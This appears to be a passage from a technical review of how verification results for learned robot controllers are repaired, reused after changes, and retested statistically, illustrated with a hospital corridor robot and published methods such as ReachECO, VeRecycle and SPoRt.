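The simplest repair is to run the policy with the filter, record each state and the action the car actually took, and train the policy to copy those actions. The developer repeats this until the filter no longer intervenes. Zhou and colleagues tried it on a policy that drove well around a roundabout until they added a frictionless patch, which made the car skid out of its lane and not return. After five rounds of repair, the policy could bring the car back without the filter.

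The repair also introduced a new fault. When Zhou and colleagues removed the ice, the repaired policy still steered inwards at that spot and crossed the inner edge of the lane. The original policy had driven there without trouble when there was no ice.

After the simple repair, the improved method uses a program to adjust the recorded runs so that they remain safe but resemble the original policy's choices as closely as possible. The policy then trains on the adjusted runs. The resulting policy kept the car in its lane once the ice was gone. With the ice in place, the car averaged 7.9 metres per second, compared with 7.5 after the simple repair and a target of 8.

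In a second problem, a car had to climb a hill without arriving too fast. The original policy took 83.8 steps on average but broke the speed limit. The policy took 89.3 steps after the simple repair and 84.9 after the improved one.

The evidence that the driving policies no longer needed the filter is thin, because Zhou and colleagues collected only ten runs per round.

Training a revised policy to imitate the original doesn't guarantee that the two will match in any given state, because changing a network's weights can affect its output in every state. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using controllers that divide the state space into cells and use one action per cell. Its program can then change the action in one cell without changing the others.

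The cell in which a failure appears is often not the one that needs changing. A car about to hit an obstacle may be going too fast for braking to help, so the mistake happened earlier. The program, called ReachECO, searches backwards for it:

1. It follows all the states that the system could reach, step by step, until some of them might become unsafe.
2. It looks for different actions that would keep those states safe.
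3. If there are none, it goes back one step and looks for an action there that keeps the system safe for one step longer. It continues backwards as far as necessary.
4. It combines the changes required by all the failures. Two failures may call for different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for one set of actions that satisfies every requirement, preferably close to the original.
5. It changes those cells and resumes the verification from the earliest step that the changes affect.

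The last step is essential because a new action in one cell changes which cells the system enters later. Kresse and colleagues proved that any controller the program returns is safe over the verified horizon. Under stated conditions, the program always ends and returns either such a controller or "Unknown".

They compared local repair with fine-tuning (training an existing network a little further) on a car that follows another at a safe distance. Both methods received the exact set of states from which a collision was unavoidable, and both produced controllers that passed verification. Local repair changed about 8% of the cells and took 2 seconds, while fine-tuning changed about 97% and took 25 seconds.

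When the only information given to the methods was which states were collisions, local repair still succeeded for all five controllers. It changed about 13% of the cells in 19 seconds, and the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Another fine-tuning method, which trained conventional networks for 200,000 more steps, did not eliminate all collisions in any network, and in some attempts the reward fell sharply.

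In another test, a car had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verification found a possible failure after three steps. ReachECO removed it by changing 39 cells in 42 seconds. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the failure was too rare to appear in the simulations or was a false alarm caused by the verification's approximations. Even if the change was unnecessary, a developer can accept it more easily because it affects only 39 cells.

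ReachECO gives a worst-case guarantee, not a probabilistic one, so it can't allow for a small remaining risk. The test systems had few variables, and Kresse and colleagues consider larger systems the most important challenge. The method also doesn't apply to an ordinary network without cells.

### Growing a verified region

A developer without a usable model can run the repair loop on simulations. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* describes Curr-ES, a method that searches for both a policy and the largest region of starting states from which that policy passes a statistical test. Curr-ES builds on *SMC-ES*, which searches for a policy within a fixed set of conditions.

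Curr-ES trains with an *evolution strategy*. It makes many slightly altered copies of the network, simulates complete runs with each, and moves the weights towards those of the copies that did best. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026), which uses the same approach, explains that scoring complete runs helps at high control frequencies, where reinforcement learning often struggles because each state is almost identical to the next.

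The full procedure is:

1. Start with a small region in which a simple linear controller is provably safe under an approximate model.
2. Train the network on a set of scenarios from the region, with an emphasis on those where it does worst. A scenario is a starting state with a sequence of disturbances.
3. Test the network on newly drawn scenarios. If any fail, add them to the training set, train again and restart the test from zero.
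4. If the network passes, enlarge the region in one direction and return to step 2, starting from the present network.
5. If training can't produce a network that passes in the enlarged region, go back to the last one that did and stop enlarging in that direction. Finish when no direction is left.

The final test is meant to show, with 99% confidence, that the policy breaks a safety limit or falls below its promised performance in at most 1% of scenarios. The zero-failure rule requires 459 scenarios without a failure to show this. Restarting the test after a failure lowers the real confidence below 99%.

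The verified region grew to 6.14 times the linear controller's region for a cart with a pole, and to 224.04 times for a drone with four rotors. If these factors measure volume, both regions stretched by an average of about 57% in each direction, and the drone's factor is larger because the drone has 12 state variables while the cart has four (1.57⁴ is about 6 and 1.57¹² is about 224).

Four policies from standard reinforcement learning failed the same tests. In the enlarged regions, they broke a safety limit in 7% to 20% of scenarios for the cart and 15% to 54% for the drone. Enlarging the regions also seems to produce better policies. In a detailed drone simulator, the first-stage policies failed to complete the course, while the final-stage ones completed it.

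Physical tests in a flight cage gave similar results. With a powerful fan blowing at the drone, the linear controller failed, while the policies from the final stage completed the task. These tests involved few runs and no people.

Training the drone's policy took 14 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, or 32 hours with sensor and motor noise added. The standard methods took about 10 hours on a single core. A corridor simulation with pedestrians would probably take more computing time per run.

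### Choosing another policy

Repairing a policy may take more effort than replacing it with another from the same training programme. Amir and colleagues used verification to choose among their 780 navigation policies, all of which had reached the goal in at least 96% of training runs. Besides the three types of collision, they checked whether the robot could get stuck in three types of endless turning.

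At least one type of collision was possible with 752 of the policies. When Amir and colleagues also checked for endless turns, only two policies passed every check. One was much more cautious and would drive forward only if an obstacle was twice as far away as the other policy required. The developer could therefore choose the less cautious policy for shorter routes without giving up any of the verified properties.

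The results also show that further training does not reliably repair a policy. Amir and colleagues saved each policy at five points during training. With one training method, there were 21 cases in which a policy at first avoided endless turning in one direction but lost this property as training continued. The other two methods had 10 and 1 such cases.

A policy failed these checks if a single combination of sensor readings could cause a collision, even if that combination would almost never occur. Most of the rejected policies might still meet a 1% limit on the collision probability.

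### Requirements that no policy can meet

Repair sometimes fails because no policy can meet the requirement. A developer with an MDP can check for this before starting. Zhou and Li note that a program can calculate the policy with the lowest failure probability. If even this policy exceeds the limit, retraining will not help.

Suppose that full braking is the safest action when the robot is beside a person in the corridor, and that it still leaves a 1.2% chance of a collision in the next half second. No policy can then meet a 1% limit from "near". The developer has to change something else, for example by fitting better brakes or lowering the robot's top speed so that it is moving more slowly when someone appears. The hospital could instead accept a guarantee that covers only starts from "clear", but people already beside the robot would then have no guarantee.

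A policy can also meet a safety requirement but fail at its task. In another of Zhou and Li's tests, a car had to reach a hilltop within 66 steps while obeying speed limits near the edges. With the probability of speeding capped at 30%, the car reached the top in 64 steps on average, compared with 54 for the policy that only imitated the expert. With a cap of 20%, the policy met the safety requirement but the car never reached the top, and the safest policy of all kept the car at the bottom of the valley.

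When a repair program fails, as when a search for a certificate fails, this often doesn't show that no solution exists. Kresse and colleagues proved that an exhaustive search finds a repair whenever one exists within ReachECO's approximation of the motion, but they consider such a search largely unrealistic because there can be too many actions to try. If Curr-ES fails to enlarge the region, the training may only have stopped too early.

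## Which proofs survive a change

A safety proof covers one policy, on one robot, in one set of surroundings, and all of these change while the robot is in use. Developers retrain the policy, brakes wear, someone parks a trolley in the corridor and visiting hours get busier. Redoing all of it after every change can take a lot of computing time, so it is useful to know which parts of the old proof still hold.

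Suppose the corridor robot starts to meet people in 8% of steps instead of 5%, but the robot and its behaviour beside a person stay the same. Under the recursion, the original policy's 20-step collision probability from "clear" rises from 0.0099 to 0.0154, so its 1% guarantee no longer holds. The repaired policy, which halves the collision probability beside a person, rises from 0.0050 to 0.0077 and keeps its guarantee from "clear". It would keep it even if the robot met people in 10% of steps, with a probability of about 0.0095. From "near", the repaired policy already failed narrowly at 0.0102, and meeting people in 8% of steps raises that to 0.0128.

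### What each kind of change breaks

A certificate has to meet separate conditions on the starting states, on the unsafe states and on its average value after one step. A change usually affects only some of them:

| What changes | Example in the corridor | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | A retrained network | The average after one step, possibly in every state |
| Robot dynamics | Worn brakes or a wet floor | The average, in states where the robot now moves differently |
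| Obstacles | A parked trolley | That the new unsafe states have high values; also the average, if the policy reacts to the obstacle |
| People | More visitors, or faster ones | The average, wherever a person is present or may appear |
| Sensors | A dirty laser scanner | The average, wherever new readings make the policy act differently |
| Requirement | A stricter limit or more starting states | That new starting states have low values; for a stricter limit, the unsafe states and the average too |

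If the developer has a transition table, a change to the requirement is the easiest kind to handle, because the table stays the same. For example, extending the horizon by one step takes only one more round of the recursion.

One change often causes another. A new policy may alter how people walk, and a new sensor alters the policy's input. Whether the law treats the changed robot as a new machine is a separate question.

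Trial results can't be divided into conditions like this because they come from the closed loop as a whole. A change to the policy, the robot or the surroundings therefore puts all 299 collision-free windows in doubt.

### Unknown behaviour in one area

*VeRecycle*, by Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, deals with changes in a known region of states, such as a wet patch on a warehouse floor. The developer doesn't need to know how the robot will behave there, for example whether it will skid, stop or drive on as usual. The policy and the certificate stay the same.

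Let ρ be the probability of success that the certificate originally proved, and let m be its lowest value in the changed region. If m is at least 1, the old certificate still proves a success probability of

min(ρ, 1 − 1/m)

The proof treats every entry into the region as a failure. Until the robot enters, it moves as before, so the certificate's value still behaves like the gambler's money. The value starts at 1 or less, and the probability that it ever reaches m is at most 1/m. The original unsafe states have values of at least 1/(1 − ρ), so either kind of failure requires the value to reach at least the lower of m and 1/(1 − ρ). The probability of failing in either way is therefore at most the larger of 1/m and 1 − ρ, and the two bounds need not be added.

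In the example, a robot works in a warehouse of nine rooms, arranged three by three and numbered 0 to 8. One of its policies drives it from room 4, in the center, to room 5, on the right, and a certificate proves that it arrives without hitting a wall with probability at least 0.88. The certificate's values at the walls are therefore at least 8.3. Then an obstacle appears in room 2, which is next to room 5 but not on the way. The guarantee falls to 0.70, so the lowest value in room 2 must be about 3.3. If every value in room 2 had been at least 8.3, the guarantee would still be 0.88.

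If m is below 1, the old certificate gives no bound. A run may start with a value as high as 1, so the certificate doesn't rule out every run entering the region.

Lutz and her co-authors also proved that the old certificate can't support a higher guarantee while the behaviour in the region is unknown. The robot might freeze as soon as it enters, and the certificate's average would then stop falling there. That is allowed only where the certificate's value is at least 1/(1 − ρ′), where ρ′ is the new guarantee.

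For a neural certificate, the program calculates a lower and an upper limit on m by passing ranges through the network, and uses the lower limit for the guarantee. If even the upper limit gives too low a figure, a finer grid can't help, so it is worth paying for new training or for measurements of the changed floor.

The method is most useful when the robot has another way to its destination. The warehouse robot originally drove from room 0 to room 8 through rooms 1, 2 and 5. This route has no guarantee when conditions in room 2 are unknown. The route through rooms 3, 4 and 7 has guarantees of 0.88, 0.84, 0.75 and 0.62 for its four legs, which multiply to at least 0.33. Multiplying is valid because each leg's guarantee holds from every state in which the previous leg can end. The program finds the best route by giving each leg a length of −log p, where p is its guarantee, and running an ordinary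 shortest-path search. The shortest route has the highest product.

A guarantee of 33% allows the robot to fail two times out of three, so nobody would accept it around people. But the program obtained it without training anything. Lutz and her co-authors compared this with full re-certification, which assumed the worst case, a robot that freezes in the changed room. They tested nine legs with seven possible changed rooms. Training a new certificate took 919 seconds on average. Refining the old one took about a tenth of that time, and the formula about a thousandth. These are the average guarantees for the whole route:

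| Method | Changed room next to the destination | Changed room elsewhere | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula applied to the old certificates | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Old certificates, refined and checked again | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| New certificates from scratch | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The formula did better than training from scratch, and it was clearly worse than refinement only when the changed room was next to the destination. The certificates for the last legs were *loose*, with low values in rooms that the robot had no reason to visit. A low value does no harm while conditions stay the same, but it lowers m when one of those rooms changes. Seven of the nine original certificates had this fault. Developers who expect changes therefore have a reason to train certificates with high values everywhere off the route.

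The warehouse model has only two state variables, and the robot must be able to mostly avoid the changed region, but people don't stay in one region. If a developer no longer knew how the corridor robot behaves beside a person, the changed region would be the state "near". The robot enters that state within 20 steps with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so the developer could guarantee safety with a probability of at most 36%.

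### A new obstacle

An obstacle that stays in place for weeks, such as a trolley, justifies more work than a short-lived one, such as a puddle. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that restores the full guarantee by changing the policy and the certificate only near the new obstacle.

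For systems without randomness, a simpler certificate can be used. It assigns each state a value, which is at most 0 in the starting states and above 0 in the unsafe states. After each step, the value is at most λ times its previous value, where λ lies between 0 and 1. A value of 0 or less therefore never becomes positive, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. A new obstacle breaks this proof if it makes any state with a value of 0 or less unsafe.

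The repair goes as follows:

1. Draw a box around the obstacle, with a margin. If the obstacle covers positions 2 to 3 on a line and the margin is 1, the box covers 1 to 4.
2. Keep the policy and recalculate only the last layer of the certificate network for use inside the box.
3. If no suitable last layer exists, adjust the policy inside the box too, and try again.
4. If this runs out of time, train a new policy and a new certificate for the box alone.
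5. Work out where the system can enter and leave the box, and check that the old and new certificates fit together there.

Step 2 is fast because the network's output is a weighted sum of the quantities its earlier layers calculate. With those layers fixed, every condition is linear in the weights of that sum, so a standard linear program can solve for them. As in other checks of neural certificates, the program tests the conditions on a grid of states with a Lipschitz margin. If it finds no solution, it outputs the total amount by which the conditions fail, and step 3 changes the policy to reduce this amount.

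Step 5 is necessary because each certificate is valid only on its own side of the boundary. Without this check, a robot could enter the box in a state where the new certificate is already positive, and neither certificate would rule out a collision. The check requires the value after each crossing to be at most the allowed fraction of the value before it, even in the worst case.

Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one after another, to each of four small simulated systems. These are the times in seconds for the first three:

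| System | Full retraining, first obstacle | Local repair, first | Local repair, second | Local repair, third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 | 68 | 14 | 14 |
| B2 | 1,310 | 50 | 54 | 11 |
| Car on a hill | 1,114 | 322 | 29 | 29 |
| Pendulum | Failed | 932 | 83 | 86 |

Full retraining found no certificate within two hours for the pendulum, or for the second and third obstacles in any system. Lv and colleagues report that local repair was 17.3 times faster on average where both methods succeeded, but that average covers only three cases, with speedups from 3.5 to 26 times. Local repair mostly took less time for later obstacles than for the first because it could start from a certificate it had already repaired.

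For the car and the pendulum, a box at 60% of the standard size left too little room for any repair. At 140%, the program had to train a new policy and certificate, which took about 7 and 14 minutes. After five obstacles appeared, the systems earned 16.2% less reward on average than the original policy had earned without them.

A safety filter could also keep the robot away from a trolley, but it has to intervene every time the robot passes. In 200 runs of B1 with three new obstacles, a filter intervened 1,354 times and used 573 seconds of computing time, and 97% of the runs succeeded. Local repair used 96 seconds, including the repairs, and every run succeeded.

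The guarantee doesn't include a failure probability, so it can't account for people who step out of doorways at random. It also holds only if the sensors outline the obstacle correctly. While the program runs, which may take 15 minutes, the robot needs another way to stay safe, such as waiting or taking another corridor.

### One proof for a range of conditions

Some changes are predictable. A hospital knows that the corridor will be busier in winter, although not by how much. The developer can then leave the uncertain quantity as an unknown in the proof. Let u be the probability that the robot meets someone at a given step, and take the repaired policy with a 0.5% collision probability per step beside a person. Give the three states these values:

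- clear: 0
- near: 0.005 / (0.9 + u)
- collision: 1

From "clear" and from "near" alike, the average after one step rises by 0.005u / (0.9 + u). Over 20 steps, the collision probability from "clear" is therefore at most

0.1u / (0.9 + u)

This is 0.0053 for u = 0.05, 0.0082 for u = 0.08 and exactly 0.01 for u = 0.10. One proof covers every encounter rate up to 10%, and the hospital only has to monitor that the rate stays within that limit.

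Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, automate this kind of proof for systems with infinitely many states. They treat each unknown parameter as an extra state variable that never changes during a run. A certificate for the enlarged system then assigns a value to every pair of a state and a parameter setting, and the usual conditions must hold for every pair. This makes most existing types of certificate usable for parametric models.

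Their program can also divide a range of parameter settings into good and bad ones. It first tries to prove that the requirement holds for all settings in a box. If this fails, it tries to prove that the requirement is violated for all of them. If that fails too, it cuts the box in half along its longest side and repeats the process on each half. The smallest boxes end up along the border between good and bad settings.

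The program requires the equations of motion and the certificates to be polynomials. Mallik and Žikelić tested it only on a random walk along a line, with one or two unknown parameters. In one version with a single parameter, the program classified 87.5% of the parameter's range in 83 seconds. In another version, it hadn't classified that much after 15 minutes with either of the two solvers they tried. A model of a robot and a pedestrian would need about eight state variables, plus any unknown parameters, and most learned policies aren't polynomials.

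A range can only cover changes that someone anticipated. For unanticipated changes, *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) proposes checking the certificate while the system runs. A monitor predicts which region the system could soon reach and verifies the certificate only there. This avoids verifying the whole state space in advance, but the check has to finish before the system reaches that region.

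### Keeping new weights inside a certified box

The effects of retraining are harder to contain than those of a wet floor because changing one weight can alter the policy's actions in every state. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) aims to adapt a policy to a new task while keeping it safe on the old one. Before retraining, it sets a limit on how far each weight may move.

The developer supplies a rule that marks actions as unsafe, such as "next to a hole, moving towards it is unsafe". The program lists every state with at least one unsafe action. It then looks for the largest box around the current weights in which the policy's preferred action in each listed state is always safe. It checks a box by passing ranges of weights through the network, as other verifiers do with ranges of inputs.

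The preferred action is awkward to optimise because it changes abruptly as the weights change. The program therefore works with the total probability that the network gives to the safe actions. If a state has M safe actions, a total above M / (M + 1) is enough. With three safe actions, the total has to exceed 75%. At least one safe action then has a probability above 25%, and all the unsafe actions together have less than 25%, so the most probable action is safe. The test is stricter than necessary, since a policy that gives 25% to the only safe action and 18.75% to each of four unsafe ones would choose safely but fail it.

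Once the program has found the box, any gradient-based method can retrain the policy. After each update, the program moves every weight that has left the box back to the nearest edge, so the guarantee for the old task covers the final policy and every intermediate version.

Anisimov and colleagues compared this with two other methods. Plain fine-tuning trains on the new task without any restriction. *Elastic weight consolidation* adds a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most for the old task, but a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. The tests used two grid games. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes, and the holes move in the new task. In Poisoned Apple, it has to collect good apples and leave the poisoned ones. The table shows averages over ten training attempts:

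| Game | Training method | Old task: listed states with a safe choice | Old task: safe runs | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Plain fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | Certified box | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | Plain fine-tuning | 93% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple | Elastic weight consolidation | 93% | 100% | 0.86 |
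| Poisoned Apple | Certified box | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |

After plain fine-tuning in Frozen Lake, the policy still chose safely in 88% of the listed states, yet nine out of ten runs of the old task were unsafe, because one bad choice on the usual route is enough to make a run unsafe. In Poisoned Apple, the unsafe choices were in states that the agent didn't visit, so a test based on complete runs would have missed them.

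Staying inside the certified box did not reduce performance on these new tasks. On larger Frozen Lake maps, the policy remained perfectly safe on the old task, but its performance on the new task fell slightly on the largest map (8×8). The box is not guaranteed to contain a policy that performs well on the new task. Deeper networks also tend to get smaller boxes because the calculated ranges widen with every layer.

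The method isn't ready for a robot among people. It needs a finite number of states, and the policy must always take its most probable action. It also counts an action as unsafe if there is any chance that the next state is unsafe, so it can't express a 1% limit on risk. Beside a person in the corridor, even full braking may leave a small chance of a collision. Every action would then count as unsafe, but the method requires at least one safe action in every state. The guarantee also doesn't cover safety in the new task. If a hospital adapted the robot to a new wing, the certified box would guarantee safety only in the old one.

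### Transferring a probability bound to a new policy

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, derive a failure bound for a new policy from trials of an old one. Both policies have to choose their actions at random. The new policy may differ from the old one, but in no state may it make any action more than α times as probable. If the old policy fails within T steps with probability at most ε, the new one fails with probability at most

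ε · αᵀ

The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the robot's actions and of what happens after each action. Only the action probabilities differ between the two policies, and each of the T action probabilities grows by a factor of at most α. So the probability of any run, and therefore the total probability of failure, grows by a factor of at most αᵀ.

Suppose the repaired corridor policy chooses its actions at random and has a collision probability of 0.5% in 20 steps. To keep a new version within 1%, αᵀ must be at most 2, which limits α to 1.035. If the old policy brakes with probability 60% in some state, the new one may brake there with probability 62% at most. Allowing the collision probability to double over a whole shift of 57,600 steps limits α to 1.000012, so the policy can hardly change at all.

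The theorem also covers changed surroundings, with similar results. In the busier corridor, the probability of meeting someone rises from 0.05 to 0.08, a factor of 1.6. Over 20 steps, the bound is multiplied by 1.6²⁰, or about 12,000, so it far exceeds 1 and is useless. The true collision probability rises by a factor of only about 1.6. The formula applies the worst increase at every step, although the corridor stays clear in most steps.

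Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to drive around a hazard to a goal. From about 10,000 runs, they calculated that the original policy failed with probability at most 0.9%. To keep T small, they had the robot choose an action a tenth as often as usual and cut the runs to 21 steps. Even so, the bound on the new policy's failure probability reached 10% at α = 1.12 and 100% at about α = 1.25. At α = 1.12, the new policy reached the goal only 2.1% faster than the original.

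The new policies were much safer than the bound suggests. Over the same range of α, an upper bound calculated from 1,000 runs of each new policy stayed at around 2.5%. When training took the restriction into account, this figure held even at α = 100, and the robot reached the goal 14% faster. When Cloete and colleagues instead applied the restriction to a policy that had already learned to ignore the hazard, failures became much more frequent at high values of α. The formula doesn't account for this difference, so a developer who wants to make more than a tiny change still has to run new trials.

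### Checking a changed network faster

The remaining option is to verify the new network in full but reuse work from the old proof. Many verifiers split a hard question into cases. For example, a common type of neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, so the verifier can consider those two cases separately and handle the neuron exactly in each. It keeps splitting until it can settle every case, which produces a tree of cases. Most of the effort often goes into branches that don't help.

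*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a program that saves this tree and reuses it for the updated network, which must have the same layout of neurons. After a small change to the weights, the same division into cases usually still works, so IVAN starts from the final cases instead of the undivided question. It also removes divisions that helped little the first time. In the paper's small worked example, a fresh proof takes nine calculations, reusing the tree takes five, and reusing the trimmed tree takes three.

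On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verification from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu networks. The largest speed-up was 43 times. Unlike the formulas for certificates and changed policies, this method doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the program still proves the property for the new network or finds a counterexample. The old tree helps less if the network has changed a lot, but the answer is still correct.

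*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) covers the opposite situation, in which the network stays the same and the developer runs a series of related checks on it. The verifier records combinations of cases that it has ruled out and skips them in later checks if the earlier result still holds. This could help when a hospital tightens a rule about when the robot must brake.

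Both methods prove facts about a single run of the network, not about the closed loop. A faster network check could speed up one part of a closed-loop proof, but the developer would still have to recalculate where the robot goes and how likely it is to collide.

A change can also make the old verification program unusable. Kresse and colleagues tried REASSURE, a repair method that leaves the original network unchanged and adds a small patch network for the unsafe regions. It changed less of the controller's behaviour than their own method did, partly because the network it started from was already safer. But their closed-loop verifier didn't support the patched network's architecture, so they couldn't verify whether the repaired controller was safe.

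## Why testing each new version weakens the evidence

Each time a developer revises the corridor robot's policy, the new version needs a new test. The rule that 299 windows without a collision show a collision probability of at most 1% per window, with 95% confidence, holds for one policy tested once. A policy whose true collision probability is exactly 1% passes this test 5% of the time. If the developer tests ten versions and none is better than that, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The passing version's test record doesn't show whether other versions failed before it.

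Repeated testing raises the chance of a false pass much less for policies far above the limit. At a true risk of 2%, a version passes about once in 420 attempts, and the chance that at least one of ten such versions passes is only 2.4%. The problem mainly affects policies that are slightly too dangerous, which a series of partial repairs can easily produce.

### Old scenarios and known failures

The 40% assumes that every version faces 299 newly drawn windows. Reusing the same windows in a simulator weakens the evidence further. Suppose a policy collides in 5% of windows and so fails about 15 of the 299 stored ones. The developer retrains it on those 15 until it handles them all. The new version passes the whole set, even if it still collides in nearly 5% of new windows.

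Counterexamples from a repair loop have the same defect. Training continues until the policy handles them, so passing them shows only that training has finished. A collision in an old counterexample is still a good reason to reject a new version.

### Dividing the permitted error

A developer can fix this by drawing fresh scenarios for every test and dividing the permitted error among the versions. By Boole's inequality, ten tests with an error of 0.5% each have a total error of at most 5%. Each test then requires 528 windows without a collision, which takes 88 minutes instead of 50. It doesn't matter how the developer arrived at a version, because the new windows were not used in its training.

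Failed tests are shorter because the tester can stop at the first collision. At a true risk of 1%, the first collision comes after about 100 windows on average. But good policies are less likely to pass the stricter test. To have a 90% chance of completing 528 windows without a collision, a policy needs a true risk of about 0.02%, compared with 0.035% for 299 windows.

A developer who doesn't know how many versions there will be can use shares that shrink but never add up to more than 5%. One choice gives version k a share of 5% / (k(k + 1)), and another halves the share each time. These are the collision-free windows that each version needs:

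| Version | Ten equal shares | 5% / (k(k + 1)) | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 528 | 368 | 368 |
| 2nd | 528 | 477 | 437 |
| 10th | 528 | 766 | 988 |
| 100th | Not covered | 1,216 | 7,195 |

The developer has to fix the shares before the first test and count every version tested, including the abandoned ones.

When scenarios are too expensive to replace, the tester can limit what the developer learns from them. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) studies this for updates to machine-learning algorithms in general. If the tester reports only "pass" or "fail", a new version can depend on the test data only through the earlier answers. The possible versions form a tree that branches at each answer, and the tester divides the permitted error among all the versions in the tree. Ten rounds give 1,023 possible versions and require 988 scenarios without a collision.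 If the developer stops at the first pass, only ten versions are possible, and the same 528 scenarios can be used to test them all. The scheme fails if the tester reveals which scenarios ended in a collision.

### Whether published repair loops make the correction

*SMC-ES* and its successor Curr-ES, from *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, avoid reusing scenarios by drawing new ones for each test, but neither divides the allowed error among the tests. The algorithm in *SMC-ES* allows the full 1% error in every round, although the proof of its guarantee covers a single test. The Curr-ES paper limits the guarantee to the final policy, but that policy was selected because it passed. Curr-ES also runs further tests each time it enlarges the region. With tests of the minimum length, 459 scenarios, thirty tests of borderline policies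 would produce at least one false pass about 26% of the time.

The actual tests seem to be longer. *SMC-ES* reports validation on well over 1,000 consecutive scenarios. A policy with a 1% risk completes 1,000 scenarios without failure only 0.0043% of the time, so even over 230 such tests, the total chance of wrongly passing a policy with that risk would stay below 1%. If Curr-ES runs tests of similar length, the missing correction probably makes little difference to its results either. A developer who copied the loop with shorter tests would lose this protection.

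### Tests that can stop at any time

A *sequential test* lets the tester check the results after every trial and decide whether to continue. The tester starts with a notional £1 and bets that the robot's collision probability per trial is 0.2% rather than 1%. Each trial without a collision multiplies the money by 0.998 / 0.99, and each collision multiplies it by 0.002 / 0.01, or 0.2. If the true risk is 1% or more, the money doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality for nonnegative supermartingales, the probability that it ever reaches £20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore stop and conclude that the risk is below 1% as soon as the money reaches £20.

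| Collisions so far | Windows, number fixed in advance | Windows, sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 373 |
| 1 | 473 | 574 |
| 2 | 628 | 775 |
| 3 | 773 | 976 |

The sequential test needs about a quarter more windows, but the tester doesn't have to choose the row beforehand and can keep testing after a collision.

The tester has to start again with £1 for each new version. If the tester carried over the old version's winnings, reaching £20 would show only that at least one of the versions was below 1%. To allow for ten versions, the tester has to reach £200 on each one.

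Robotics researchers have developed sequential tests mainly for comparing two policies. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that evaluators can typically run only 10 to 60 trials per setting, because someone has to reset the scene after each one and large policies run slowly. With their method, STEP, evaluators check after each pair of trials whether the evidence is strong enough to declare a winner. If it is still too weak when they reach a maximum number of trials set in advance, they declare no winner. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

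STEP counts only success and failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, also use partial credit, with scores from 0 to 1. After each pair of trials, they multiply a running total by

1 + ξ (new score − old score)

where ξ is a stake between 0 and 1, chosen from earlier results only. The test declares the new policy better when the total reaches 20, for an error of 5%. With a stake of 0.5 and scores that are always 0.9 and 0.5, this takes 17 pairs. On data from more than 4,500 physical and 2,000 simulated trials, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests. *AnyRank* (2026) extends sequential testing to rankings of several policies.

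A better policy's collision probability can still exceed the safety limit, and small comparisons provide almost no information about rare collisions. A fixed-size test would need roughly 3,700 windows per policy to have an 80% chance of showing that a policy with a 0.5% collision probability is safer than one with 1%.

### What the old version's record is worth

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test evidence for a reliability claim only if it comes from the same version of the software. Under this rule, an old version's record doesn't support a claim about the new one, even if the old version drove for months without a collision. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, object to either reusing old evidence in full or discarding it. Full reuse can make developers overconfident, while discarding the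 record wastes useful information.

Ordinary Bayesian analysis begins with a *prior*, a complete probability distribution over the robot's possible collision rates, and updates it with the test results. Few people can justify a complete distribution, and when the tests contain no collisions, the result depends heavily on which one they choose. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only one or two limited statements of belief. It then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those statements would give.

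*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) derives formulas for combining confidence held before testing with test results, both for one version and for a replacement. Suppose that checks of the brakes and the safety filter make an assessor 90% sure, before testing, that the corridor robot's collision probability is at most 0.01%. After 76 clean windows, the assessor can be 95% sure that the probability is at most 1%. An assessor who starts only 10% sure needs 517 clean windows to reach the same conclusion. Unlike the 95% in the 299-window test, this 95% is a degree of belief about one robot and depends on what the assessor believed before testing.

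For a new version, the assessor adds a second statement: the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. With the same starting belief about the old version, the formula gives these numbers of clean windows for the new one:

| Belief that the new version is no worse | After 76 clean windows by the old version | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
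| 99% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 79 | 22 | 112 |
| 80% | 192 | 181 | 271 |

If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, windows from the old version count as much as new ones. If the assessor is only 80% certain, the new version needs more windows than the old one did, because the assessor's 90% belief was about the old version.

The rise in the last column is also real. Even a robot with a collision probability of 0.01% would have only a 37% chance of completing 10,000 windows without a collision, so a clean record that long makes it more likely that the old version was almost perfect. In the worst case that the stated beliefs allow, the new version is worse exactly when the old one was almost perfect, and its collision probability is then at the 1% limit.

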